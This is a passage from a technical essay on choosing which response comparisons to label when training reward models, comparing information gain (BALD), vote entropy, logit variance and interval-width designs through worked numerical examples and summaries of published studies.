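1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

The volume removal score depends only on the mean prediction p̄ and is highest at p̄ = 0.5. If a robot shows a person two identical movements, every reward function predicts 0.5, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. Either answer halves the weight of every reward function, which removes a lot of weight but leaves their relative credibility unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal had worked in earlier studies because the search for a question often stopped at a local optimum.

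Nearly identical options have the same problem. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. This question divides the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference between the two options.

Information gain, the same quantity as BALD, gives identical options the lowest possible score, zero. Bıyık and colleagues describe its two terms as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the person's own uncertainty when answering. The score is high when the robot cannot predict the answer but the person would find it easy to give, whatever their preferences. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal.

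They compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control system, a car in traffic, a machine that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. Each reward function was a weighted sum of a few features of the movement. They created 100 simulated users with random weights and selected questions from 500,000 random pairs of movements. Information gain aligned the learned weights with the true ones faster on all four tasks. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

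They repeated the test with a third answer, "About Equal", which the simulated users chose more often when the options were close. With their settings, a user who saw two identical movements would choose it 46% of the time. Identical options then no longer maximised volume removal, and volume removal gave better results than before, but learning was still faster with information gain.

The user study had 15 participants for the car and tossing tasks and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal more often produced options they could not tell apart, significantly so for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing machine (p < 0.005). Participants also preferred the final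 behaviour learned from information gain in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers did not test this on the Fetch robot because optimising its movements would have taken too long.

Information gain has a fixed unit, so Bıyık and colleagues could also use it to decide when to stop asking questions. They subtract a cost from each question's score and stop when every question scores below zero. They prove that this is optimal if the cost is in the same unit as the information. For paid comparisons, someone would first have to decide how much money one bit of information about the reward is worth.

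These results are good evidence against choosing questions by the mean prediction alone. They are weaker evidence that BALD beats other measures of disagreement, because the comparison did not include vote entropy or logit variance. The simulated users also answered according to the same response formula used in the score. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as accurate as its model of how people choose.

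### When the noise model is wrong

BALD subtracts the committee's predicted uncertainty in people's answers. If that prediction is wrong, BALD can select the wrong comparisons. Suppose half the committee predicts 0.2 and half predicts 0.8 for one comparison, giving a score of 0.193 nats. For another, the predictions are 0.05 and 0.95, giving 0.495. If people's answers to the second were much less consistent than predicted, and the predictions should have been 0.3 and 0.7, its score would drop to 0.082 and the first comparison would be the better choice.

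Noise that affects every comparison equally does less harm. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, a prediction of 0.05 becomes 0.095 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.23. The two scores fall to 0.379 and 0.154, but their order stays the same.

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how BALD performs when people depart from the model. Their motivating example was choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Boestler and colleagues had earlier found that, for some repeated comparisons of this kind, people gave a different answer from their usual one 10% to 18% of the time.

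The test used simulated people, who compared cases described by 3 to 15 features. In most simulations, they valued each case by a weighted sum of its features. At each step, BALD selected one of 1,000 random comparisons, up to a total of 50 answers. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the answers and measured how often it predicted the person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons, averaging over 50 simulated people. They compared BALD with random selection and with a rule that picks the comparison closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Both active methods beat random selection when preferences were stable, answers had no noise and the model was of the right kind.

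They then added two kinds of noise. With the first kind, the person's weights stayed fixed, but each judgement of which case was better had a random error. BALD still beat random selection at high noise levels, and at one fairly high level it moved ahead after about 20 comparisons. The decision-boundary rule lost its advantage as the noise increased. With the second kind, the person's weights varied randomly from question to question, and both active methods did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level.

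A likely reason is that varying weights cause larger errors when the two cases differ more, and BALD often treats those comparisons as easy for people. But the two kinds of noise also differed in size, which may explain part of the contrast. If the features are spread evenly from 1 to 10, a setting of 1 for the varying weights produces errors about four times as large as a setting of 1 for the judgements.

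The gains also disappeared when the model left out much of what determined the person's choices. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed decision trees, gave weight to combinations of features, or used features not included in the model. BALD kept an advantage when only a few combinations were missing. As the mismatch grew, BALD's accuracy approached that of random selection, and for decision trees with few features both active methods were sometimes worse than random.

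Changes of mind hurt BALD's performance the most. In one test, the simulated person began by weighing every feature and later considered only the most important one. With five features and a change after ten comparisons, BALD overtook random selection again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, it did no better than random selection for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. Answers from before the change still influenced which questions it chose. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving older answers less weight, which requires some idea of when preferences are likely to shift.

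These simulations are small and use linear models, so the thresholds will not carry over to neural reward models. The result on varying weights is still a reason for caution with neural models, because developers usually pool answers from many labellers who care about different things. If the training data doesn't identify who gave each answer, the pooled answers are much like those of one person whose weights change with every question.

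## Variance of the raw reward difference

Vote entropy and BALD both convert the members' reward differences into something else first, either votes or probabilities. Logit variance uses the differences as they are. If Δ̄ is the committee's mean reward difference, the score is

(1/K) Σ (Δ_k − Δ̄)².

The five-member committee from the earlier examples has reward differences of 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6. Their mean is 0.54 and their variance is 0.63. If the last difference changes from −0.6 to −6, the variance rises twelvefold to 7.76. The same change roughly triples BALD and leaves vote entropy unchanged. Whether this sensitivity helps depends on how meaningful the sizes of the reward differences are.

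### Offsets cancel only if the covariance is included

The variance of a difference expands into three terms:

Var(Δ) = Var(r(y1)) + Var(r(y2)) − 2 Cov(r(y1), r(y2)).

The covariance is needed because the comparison loss does not fix the offset in a member's rewards for a given prompt, so the offset can differ between members. Without the covariance, a program could calculate one variance per response and reuse it in every pair, but the result would count these differences in offset as disagreement. The table shows the size of this effect for a committee of three.

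| Comparison | Member 1: r(y1), r(y2) | Member 2 | Member 3 | Sum of variances | Logit variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1, 0 | 5, 4 | 9, 8 | 21.3 | 0 |
| Disputed | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

All three members give the agreed comparison a reward difference of 1, so the covariance term cancels the two variances and the score is 0. In the disputed comparison, the differences are 2, 0 and −2, and the negative covariance between the two rewards raises the score. Adding the separate variances without the covariance term would give the agreed comparison a score 16 times as high as the disputed one.

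The uncertainty measure in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) avoids this mistake. The paper studies learners that repeatedly choose two options and find out only which one wins. It measures a pair's uncertainty as the largest gap between the reward differences predicted by any two reward functions that still fit the results. This gap is zero for two identical options, however uncertain their reward is. Learners that observe rewards directly usually add up the uncertainties of the separate options instead.

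Melikidze and colleagues calculate the committee's standard deviation separately for each response and multiply it by a constant to get upper and lower bounds on that response's reward. Differing offsets between members would widen those bounds without changing any predicted preference. Subtracting each member's mean reward for the prompt removes the offsets. With two responses, this leaves rewards of Δ_k/2 and −Δ_k/2, so the sum of their variances is half the logit variance and ranks pairs in the same order.

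### One member with large rewards can decide the ranking

Taking the difference between two rewards removes each committee member's offset but not its scale. If one member trained for longer, its rewards could grow tenfold without changing how it ranks responses.

| Comparison | Original reward differences | Logit variance before | Logit variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 1, 1, −1, −1, 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
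| Agreed | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.0 | 0.02 | 12.98 |

Every member still prefers the first response in the agreed comparison, yet that comparison now scores far higher than the disputed one. The fifth member alone contributes 80% of that score. If that member's rewards kept growing, comparisons would be ranked almost entirely by the size of its reward differences, and people would label the comparisons on which it is most confident. BALD still ranks the disputed comparison first, with 0.107 nats against 0.057 for the agreed one, because it uses probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

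Dividing each member's rewards by the standard deviation of its reward differences over the pool would undo the tenfold growth. Normalisation usually also subtracts the mean reward, but that has no effect because the mean cancels in the difference. Dividing the whole committee's rewards by one shared number doesn't help, since it changes every score by the same factor.

Normalising each member separately also discards information. Suppose two members rank all responses identically, but one predicts that 60% of people will prefer a response where the other predicts 95%. More labels could show which is right, but if the two members' reward differences are proportional throughout the pool, normalisation removes this disagreement. It also stretches the small, nearly random differences of a member that has learned very little until they are as large as the other members'. A gentler correction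 rescales each member by a factor fitted to held-out labels, so that its probabilities match people's choices. This shrinks the reward differences of overconfident members and preserves their interpretation under the Bradley-Terry model.

### Variance of rewards, probabilities and votes

Two committees of two members show how far the three scores called "ensemble variance" can diverge:

| Reward differences | Logit variance | Probability variance | Vote variance |
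|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| 5 and 7 | 1 | 0.000008 | 0 |

Logit variance is the same in both cases, while probability variance is about 6,400 times higher in the first. The gap comes from the slope of the sigmoid curve, p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at a reward difference of zero and falls towards zero on both sides. Ben Yahmed and colleagues calculate that if rewards can range from −5 to 5, the slope can be as low as 1/22,000. When members differ only slightly, probability variance is roughly logit variance times the square of the slope, and BALD is roughly logit variance times half the slope.

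The rule that Shin and colleagues attribute to Christiano and colleagues is vote variance. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also defines ensemble disagreement as the variance of the predicted label, and calls it the most common uncertainty-based acquisition rule. So these papers' comparisons of "disagreement" with information gain do not test logit variance. There seems to be no direct test of logit variance against BALD on preference data. The case for logit variance rests on theory and on experiments with a closely related measure, the width of a confidence interval.

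### Disagreement that probabilities hide

Logit variance does not saturate. Two members with reward differences of 5 and 7 predict probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999 that the first response is better, so any score based on probabilities shows almost no disagreement, even though the members differ considerably on how much better it is.

A person's answer reveals very little about such a disagreement. If the true difference is 5, it would take about 390 independent answers, on average, to favour 5 over 7 by 19 to 1. About six answers would give the same odds for a committee split between 1 and −1. Logit variance gives both comparisons the same score, although the first takes about 60 times as many answers to settle.

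Measuring a large reward difference in steps can take fewer labels. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by 6 and a third response's reward lies halfway between them. Comparing each response with the third gives two differences of 3, where the sigmoid is much steeper. Splitting the labels between those two comparisons measures the total difference to the same precision with about a fifth as many labels. A rule that ranks pairs by logit variance alone would tend to select the direct comparison, because the committee members' estimates differ most there.

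### Interval width and G-optimal design

In a linear reward model, a response y has reward φ(y)ᵀθ, where φ(y) is the vector of its d features and θ is the vector of their weights. The reward difference between two responses y1 and y2 is therefore zᵀθ, where z = φ(y1) − φ(y2). If the committee members' weights have covariance matrix Σ, the variance of this difference, called the logit variance, is exactly zᵀΣz.

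Fitting the weights to labelled comparisons leaves an error whose covariance is approximately H⁻¹, where

H = Σ_s p_s(1 − p_s) z_s z_sᵀ

adds up the information from each labelled comparison s. A comparison's confidence interval therefore has a width proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z). If the committee's spread matches H⁻¹, ranking by logit variance is the same as ranking by interval width. Nothing guarantees that a committee of neural networks has this spread.

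G-optimal design is a classical method for spreading labels over the possible comparisons so that the widest interval is as narrow as possible. It chooses the share λ_z of labels for each comparison to minimise

max over z of zᵀM⁻¹z, where M = Σ λ_z z zᵀ.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this maximum can always be brought down to d. With T equally noisy measurements, the variance of every comparison's estimate is then at most about d/T times that of a single measurement, whatever the true weights are. A simpler way to pursue the same goal is to label the comparison with the widest interval at each step. For example, if z = (1, 0) has nine labels and z = (0, 1) has one, the estimate for z = (0, 1) has nine times the variance, so that comparison gets the next label.

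This approach is common in theoretical work. According to *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many RLHF methods choose comparisons that maximise this kind of width. *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) applies the idea to predicted probabilities, choosing labels to shrink the widest interval around them.

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a guarantee for language model prompts. Its algorithm repeatedly asks about the prompt and pair of responses with the widest interval. The loss is the largest gap, across prompts, between the reward of the best response and the reward of the response that the learned model picks. With high probability, the loss after T comparisons is at most proportional to 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors.

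They also construct a case in which random selection fails, with 10,000 prompts and two responses to each. The feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the first response is better by α/2 on every prompt. A random sample of 500 prompts has a 95% chance of missing the exception. The fitted weights are then likely to be (α, 0), which reverse the preference on that prompt. The rule that picks the widest interval selects it by the second query.

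In this example, the worst-case guarantee protects rare prompts that random selection would miss, but a mistake on one prompt in 10,000 hardly affects average performance. The bound also grows with the square root of 1 over the sigmoid's lowest slope, which is a factor of about 150 if rewards range from −5 to 5. Das and colleagues believe this dependence is unavoidable when the loss is measured in rewards.

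### A wide interval can leave the winner settled

Zhao and Jun argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that interval width is a poor guide when the aim is to predict which response people prefer, because it does not depend on where the interval lies. Suppose the estimated reward difference is 4 in one comparison, with an interval from 1 to 7, and 0.2 in another, with an interval from −0.3 to 0.7. The first interval is six times as wide, so the variance is 36 times as high, but the whole interval is above zero and the first response is almost certainly better. The second interval includes zero, so it is still unclear which response is better.

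They define success as getting the sign of every reward difference right with probability at least 1 − δ. An interval excludes zero once its half-width is smaller than the estimated margin |zᵀθ|, so a comparison with a tenth of the margin needs a hundred times the precision, measured as 1 over the variance. Their design therefore divides width by margin. It chooses label shares λ to minimise

max over z of √(zᵀH(λ)⁻¹z) / |zᵀθ|,

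where H(λ) weights each comparison's contribution to H by its share of the labels. G-optimal design has no such denominator.

The formula uses the true weights θ, which are unknown in advance, so the algorithm starts with a G-optimal round to estimate them. In each later round, it drops comparisons whose estimated margin is clearly above a threshold, halves the threshold and concentrates on the rest. At the end, it has all the comparisons from those later rounds labeled again and fits the final model to the new labels. The new labels are necessary because the confidence bound holds only if the labels used in the fit did not influence which comparisons were chosen.

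Zhao and Jun prove that the number of labels needed is at most a sum whose leading term is proportional to ρ*, the square of the minimised ratio, apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike the 1/√T guarantees, this depends on the margins in the particular problem. They also prove that any method with the same reliability needs at least

8b(1 − b) × ρ* × ln(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where b is the predicted preference at the largest true reward difference. The factor 8b(1 − b) is 1.6 when that difference is 1, but only 0.05 when it is 5, so the upper and lower bounds match less closely when some preferences are very strong.

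The other terms in the upper bound can be very large. For 100 comparisons with 15 features, reward differences of at most 1 and δ = 5%, the formula for the opening round gives more than six million labels, whereas Zhao and Jun used 75 when they tested the algorithm on a problem of this size.

They also propose a greedy rule that is much simpler to run. It picks the comparison with the highest value of

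half-width − |estimated reward difference|.

This is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. In the example above, the wide interval scores 3 − 4 = −1 and the narrow one scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the comparison with the narrow interval goes to a labeller. For a committee, the equivalent would be a multiple of the standard deviation of Δ_k, minus |Δ̄|.

Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save using an example with d comparisons that share no features, so a label on one gives no information about the others. The true reward difference is 1 for every comparison except the last, which has a small difference ε. Choosing the widest interval spreads the labels almost evenly, so every comparison gets about as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as d/ε². The greedy rule stops labeling a comparison once its winner is clear, so its total grows as d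 + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Tests of the greedy rule

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained a linear reward model on features from a frozen Gemma 2 language model, selected 50 comparisons at a time, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. They compared the rule with random selection, the widest interval, the smallest estimated margin, a streaming method that accepts the first sufficiently uncertain comparison, and D-optimal design, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights.

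The greedy rule consistently gave the most accurate reward model. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly. Choosing the smallest estimated margin started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. This pattern fits the formula, which combines interval width with the estimated margin.

They then tested how well the reward models chose among eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They judged the choices with two larger reward models, of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to both larger models, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage was largest over the streaming method and smaller over D-optimal design.

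A separate simulation tested the full design algorithm on 100 artificial comparisons with 15 features. Sixty were easy, with reward differences of 0.61 to 1.00 in either direction, and 40 were hard, with differences of about 0.045 to 0.09. Over 50 runs, the algorithm had settled the winner in more comparisons than any alternative, both after 10,048 labels and after 20,000. Choosing the smallest estimated margin did far worse than the other methods because it concentrated on the hard comparisons. These shared one direction in the feature space, so their labels gave little information about the rest.

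The simulation also shows a weakness in the design algorithm's goal, which is to make the intervals for reward differences exclude zero. A reward difference of 0.045 means that people prefer the better response 51.1% of the time. If each answer came from a separate person, it would take about 7,600 answers to that comparison for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split, and few developers would pay for that many. The measure of success also favours the algorithm, because it counts the comparisons that meet this goal.

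The experiments on human data are better evidence against relying on width alone, because accuracy and the judges' scores do not use the intervals. But these experiments used linear models with a formula for the interval, so they do not show how the greedy rule would perform with a committee of neural networks.

### When the size of the margin matters

How a reward model will be used determines what it needs to learn. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a method that lets the researcher specify which reward functions count as equivalent, for example those that rank behaviours in the same order or those that predict the same distribution of choices. The method outperformed standard information gain in a synthetic task, an assistive robotics task and a language task.

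Choosing the best of several responses requires only their ranking by reward, but training a policy also depends on how much their rewards differ. Liu and colleagues describe the usual training objective as the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by e^(Δ/τ), where Δ is the first response's reward minus the second's.

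Suppose the starting model produces a poor response 1,000 times as often as a good one, and τ = 1. Considering just these two responses, the trained policy would choose the good one 13% of the time if the reward difference were 5, and 52% of the time if it were 7. Both reward models pick the right winner, so a rule that selects only comparisons with doubtful winners would skip this one. Logit variance would select it if the committee were split between 5 and 7. Zhao and Jun's experiments would not show the effect of getting such a margin wrong, because accuracy and best-of-eight selection depend only on order. Nor do they show how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

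Even for policy training, some margins matter much more than others. The exact difference between two terrible responses has little effect on a policy that will rarely produce either. Ben Yahmed and colleagues take this into account by choosing the pair with the highest total of

estimated reward of y1 + estimated reward of y2 + uncertainty about their difference.

As learning proceeds, the rule increasingly compares good responses with one another. Their reward differences are close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and answers are most informative. The main term in the bound on the learner's total loss therefore depends on the slope at zero, which is 1/4. The sigmoid's lowest slope affects only a secondary term, but with ten features and rewards between −5 and 5, that term stays larger than the main term for about a trillion comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

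The rule performed much better in simulations than this bound suggests. Over 2,000 rounds with 30 options, using linear and neural reward models, it lost less reward than the competing methods. With kernel-based models, one of those methods performed about as well.

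## How the scores rank the same comparisons

Vote entropy, BALD and logit variance are all computed from the committee's reward differences, but each can rank different comparisons highest. A small example shows where the rankings differ, and two approximations explain why.

### Four comparisons, three rankings

Suppose a four-member committee scores four comparisons. Entropies are in nats, and each variance is the sum of squared deviations divided by four. The BALD column also gives average KL divergence, since the two are equal.

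| Comparison | Reward differences | Vote entropy | BALD | Logit variance | Probability variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| B | −3, −2, 2, 3 | 0.693 | 0.415 | 6.5 | 0.175 |
| C | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 0.033 | 5.0 | 0.0024 |
| D | −1, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.562 | 0.093 | 0.875 | 0.044 |

For D, the members' predicted preferences are 0.269, 0.622, 0.731 and 0.818, with a mean of 0.610. The entropy of that mean is 0.669, and the members' entropies average 0.576. The BALD score is the difference, 0.093.

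Vote entropy gives A and B the same score because the committee splits two against two on both. In A, no member gives either response more than a 55% chance of being preferred. In B, every member gives one response at least an 88% chance, and half of them must be wrong.

The other scores all rank B first but differ on which comparison comes second. Logit variance ranks C second, although all four members agree on the winner and differ only on how much better it is. BALD ranks D second. On D, one member picks a different winner from the rest, and no member is very confident. If the budget covers only two labels, vote entropy would select A and B, BALD would select B and D, and logit variance would select B and C.

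### Why one-sided comparisons drop down the list

The approximations given earlier, which link BALD and probability variance to logit variance when members differ only slightly, follow in five steps:

1. Write each predicted preference as p_k = p̄ + e_k. The deviations e_k average to zero.
2. The second derivative of the entropy h at p̄ is −1/(p̄(1 − p̄)), so h(p_k) ≈ h(p̄) + h′(p̄)e_k − e_k²/(2p̄(1 − p̄)).
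3. Average this over the committee. The middle term vanishes, which leaves BALD ≈ probability variance / (2p̄(1 − p̄)).
4. The sigmoid has slope p̄(1 − p̄) at p̄, so probability variance ≈ [p̄(1 − p̄)]² × logit variance.
5. Substituting step 4 into step 3 gives BALD ≈ ½ p̄(1 − p̄) × logit variance.

The three scores therefore differ in how much they down-weight comparisons where the committee predicts a strong preference for one response. Logit variance does not down-weight them. The table shows the weights the other two scores give these comparisons, relative to a comparison where the committee predicts an even split.

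| Mean prediction p̄ | p̄(1 − p̄) | BALD's relative weight | Probability variance's relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.04 | 0.0016 |

A comparison with p̄ = 0.99 needs about 25 times the logit variance of an even comparison (p̄ = 0.5) to get the same BALD score, and about 640 times to get the same probability variance.

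Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, also show that probability variance is the leading term in a series for mutual information, up to a constant factor. They expand the logarithm around a probability of 1, which makes the factor 2 for a yes-or-no answer, whatever the mean prediction. The factor in step 3 is also 2 at p̄ = 0.5, but it is about 50 at p̄ = 0.99. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) keeps this dependence on the mean prediction by dividing each option's variance by its mean probability.

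*Efficient Exploration in Binary and Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2021) describes the probability variance and the BALD score as qualitatively similar and uses the variance because it has an exact formula. The two measures rank the four comparisons here in the same order, but their rankings can differ. If A's reward differences were −0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, A would rank above C by probability variance (0.0040 against 0.0024) but below C by BALD score (0.008 against 0.033).

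The approximation in step 5 works well for A and fairly well for D, where it gives 0.104 against a true 0.093. It fails for B, where it gives 0.81, more than the 0.693 nats that a yes-or-no answer can carry. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) contains a better formula for large disagreements. For a linear reward model whose weights have a roughly normal distribution, its approximation to information gain becomes

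½ ln(1 + p(1 − p) × logit variance),

where p is the best-fitting model's prediction. The expression in step 5 is an upper bound on this one. With p̄ in place of p, the formula gives 0.48 for B and 0.095 for D.

The weight p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. Liu and colleagues use it to explain why a good comparison needs both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. Shen and colleagues liken a one-sided comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's skill.

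One-sided comparisons can still be informative when a person prefers the unexpected response. In C, the committee predicts a 3.5% chance that a person will prefer the second response. If all four members start out equally credible, that preference would raise the credibility of the member with a reward difference of 2 from 25% to 85% and yield 0.90 nats of information. A preference for the first response would yield only about 0.001 nats. BALD weights the two gains by their probabilities, which gives C a score of 0.033.

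Nearly all of C's value therefore depends on a rare answer that looks like a careless mistake. If 10% of answers are random, and the committee's predictions allow for this, C's BALD score falls by about two-thirds, to 0.012, while B's falls by less than a quarter, to 0.321. The training method can further reduce the value of such an answer. The Kalman filter in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* scales its updates by the sigmoid's slope, so answers to one-sided comparisons barely change the model.

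### What happens as members become certain

Step 5 describes members that nearly agree. At the other extreme, every member is almost certain of its answer:

- Each p_k approaches 0 or 1, so the entropy of each member's own prediction approaches zero.
- The mean prediction p̄ approaches the vote share v.
- BALD, which is h(p̄) minus the mean of h(p_k), therefore approaches h(v), the vote entropy.

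As committee members become more certain, probability variance approaches the vote variance, v(1 − v), while logit variance keeps growing. *Structural query-by-committee* (2018) shows that when classifiers predict a definite label, the information gained from an answer is the entropy of the split between them. Vote entropy is therefore the special case of BALD in which every committee member is certain of its answer.

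Multiplying all the reward differences by the same number shows how BALD moves between the extremes.

| Multiplier | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0080 | 0.0058 | 0.0011 | B, C, D, A |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.415 | 0.033 | 0.093 | B, D, C, A |
| 10 | 0.219 | 0.693 | 0.000 | 0.554 | B, D, A, C |
| Towards infinity | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.562 | A and B tied, D, C |

With a multiplier of 0.1, every mean prediction is fairly close to 0.5, so all four comparisons get nearly the same weight and BALD ranks them in the same order as logit variance. With a very large multiplier, BALD ranks them in the same order as vote entropy.

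The multiplier can represent how reliably a person answers. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator j a rationality parameter β_j, which is higher for more careful annotators, and predict the answer as sigmoid(β_j × reward difference). At β_j = 0.1, answers are so noisy that the mean prediction for C is only 0.62, so C is no longer one-sided. The best comparison to ask about therefore depends partly on who will answer it, and several methods choose the comparison and the annotator together.

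The multiplier can also grow for a bad reason, such as long training that inflates the rewards. If the whole committee's reward differences grew tenfold, A's BALD score would rise about 70-fold, although people would still find the two responses almost equally good. BALD would then lose much of its advantage over vote entropy, because it scores a toss-up like A low only when the members' probabilities are near 50%, and overconfident members give probabilities further from 50%.

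BALD also ranks confident conflict above ignorance. It is 0.693 nats for a large committee split evenly between predictions of 0 and 1, but 0.193 nats for one whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) uses cases like these to argue that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. This is a fair objection to using BALD as a general measure of uncertainty, but it matters less for choosing which comparisons to label, because a single label settles the confident split and leaves much of the other disagreement in place.

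### Near-ties split the vote

Comparison A is an example of the near-tie problem. When two responses are almost equally good, small random differences in training decide which one each member prefers, so the vote can split evenly even though the members hardly disagree about how the two responses compare.

Suppose the reward differences in a large committee follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The share of members that favour the first response is

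v = Φ(μ/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The vote share depends only on the ratio μ/s. With μ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, it is 0.69. With μ = 5 and s = 10, it is also 0.69, and vote entropy is 0.618 nats in both cases.

BALD separates them. *Active Preference Learning for Ordering Items In- and Out-of-sample* (2024) derives BALD for a Bayesian model of this kind and approximates the mean prediction as

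p̄ ≈ sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

This gives 0.51 for the narrow distribution and 0.69 for the wide one. In the narrow case, each member's prediction is almost as uncertain as the mean prediction, so BALD is only about 0.001 nats. In the wide case, most members are nearly certain, and BALD is about 0.51 nats.

The problem is likely to get worse as training succeeds. More labels shrink s, while μ settles near the true reward difference. Once s falls to 0.1, the committee votes almost unanimously on a comparison with a true difference of 1 and still splits only on comparisons with differences of a few tenths or less. Vote entropy would then fill each batch with pairs that people find almost equally good.

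Each label on such a pair provides very little information. If the true difference is 0.2, it takes about 150 independent answers, on average, to favour 0.2 over −0.2 by 19 to 1. For B, a single answer favours either 3 over −3 or −3 over 3 by 20 to 1.

The cause is that the voting criterion "discards confidence in the predictions", as Houlsby and colleagues write. They expect it to fail in the same way as choosing by the entropy of the mean prediction, which also favors toss-ups. But the entropy of the mean prediction is high for A even if all four members predict exactly 0.5, whereas vote entropy is high only if small errors put some predictions above 0.5 and others below.

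Shen and colleagues show how entropy favors near-ties in a two-dimensional simulation. The true reward has two peaks, and each rule selects 200 comparisons among 1,000 random points in each of four rounds. Choosing by the entropy of the current model's prediction mostly paired points with similar rewards, so the pairs followed the contours of the reward function. Choosing the largest predicted difference paired extreme points with many others. A batch version of BALD chose varied pairs with no clear pattern. These are observations from plots rather than measurements, but they match what the formulas predict.

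Bıyık and colleagues found that near-ties are also harder for people to answer. In simulations for *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), choosing questions by information gain reduced wrong answers most early on, when a mistake can skew the choice of all later questions.

Using BALD to break ties in vote entropy would put B ahead of A, but it would still wrongly rank A ahead of D, which has 30 times A's BALD score.

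### Which ranking suits which labels

Each of the three rankings maximises information for a different kind of label. For ordinary human choices between two responses, the order B, D, C, A makes the most sense. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people answer less consistently when the rewards are close, so BALD gives A a lower score. It also gives C a lower score, because the answer is nearly certain in advance. Some simulated annotators follow the same pattern. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a method that uses labels showing which of two preferences is stronger. Its simulated annotators make more mistakes when the two strengths are similar, which the paper describes as more realistic than spreading errors evenly over all pairs.

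Vote entropy suits labels without noise, such as those from a program that always picks the response with the higher reward. With such labels, one answer to A shows for certain which two members have the order right, just as it does for B. This is valuable if the goal is accuracy, because a wrongly ordered near-tie lowers accuracy as much as any other mistake. It is less valuable if the size of the mistake matters, because by every member's estimate the two responses differ in reward by at most 0.2 in A and at least 2 in B. Experiments with noise-free labels can therefore make vote entropy look better than it would with labels from people.

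Logit variance suits labels that measure the reward difference itself. Suppose a person rated how much better the first response is, with an error of variance σ² that does not depend on the size of the difference. For a normally distributed Δ with variance s², the rating would yield

½ ln(1 + s²/σ²)

nats, which rises with logit variance and does not depend on the mean at all. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about experimental design: dropping the weight p(1 − p) gives the right rule for a linear model with constant noise. With σ² = 1 and C's variance of 5, such a rating would yield 0.90 nats, compared with 0.033 from a yes-or-no answer.

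This complicates the case for logit variance when a developer needs accurate margins, for example to train a policy. Logit variance correctly identifies C as a comparison with an uncertain margin, but asking which response is better does little to reduce that uncertainty. Asking how much better it is may work. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded labels, which record the strength of each preference. It reports far fewer large-margin errors, in which a reward model confidently prefers the wrong response, and suggests that these models would give more reliable rewards for reinforcement learning. If the available labels record only which response is better, BALD selects more useful comparisons even for learning margins, unless the pool includes responses of intermediate quality that break a large difference into smaller ones.

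## Experiments in simulated control and robotics

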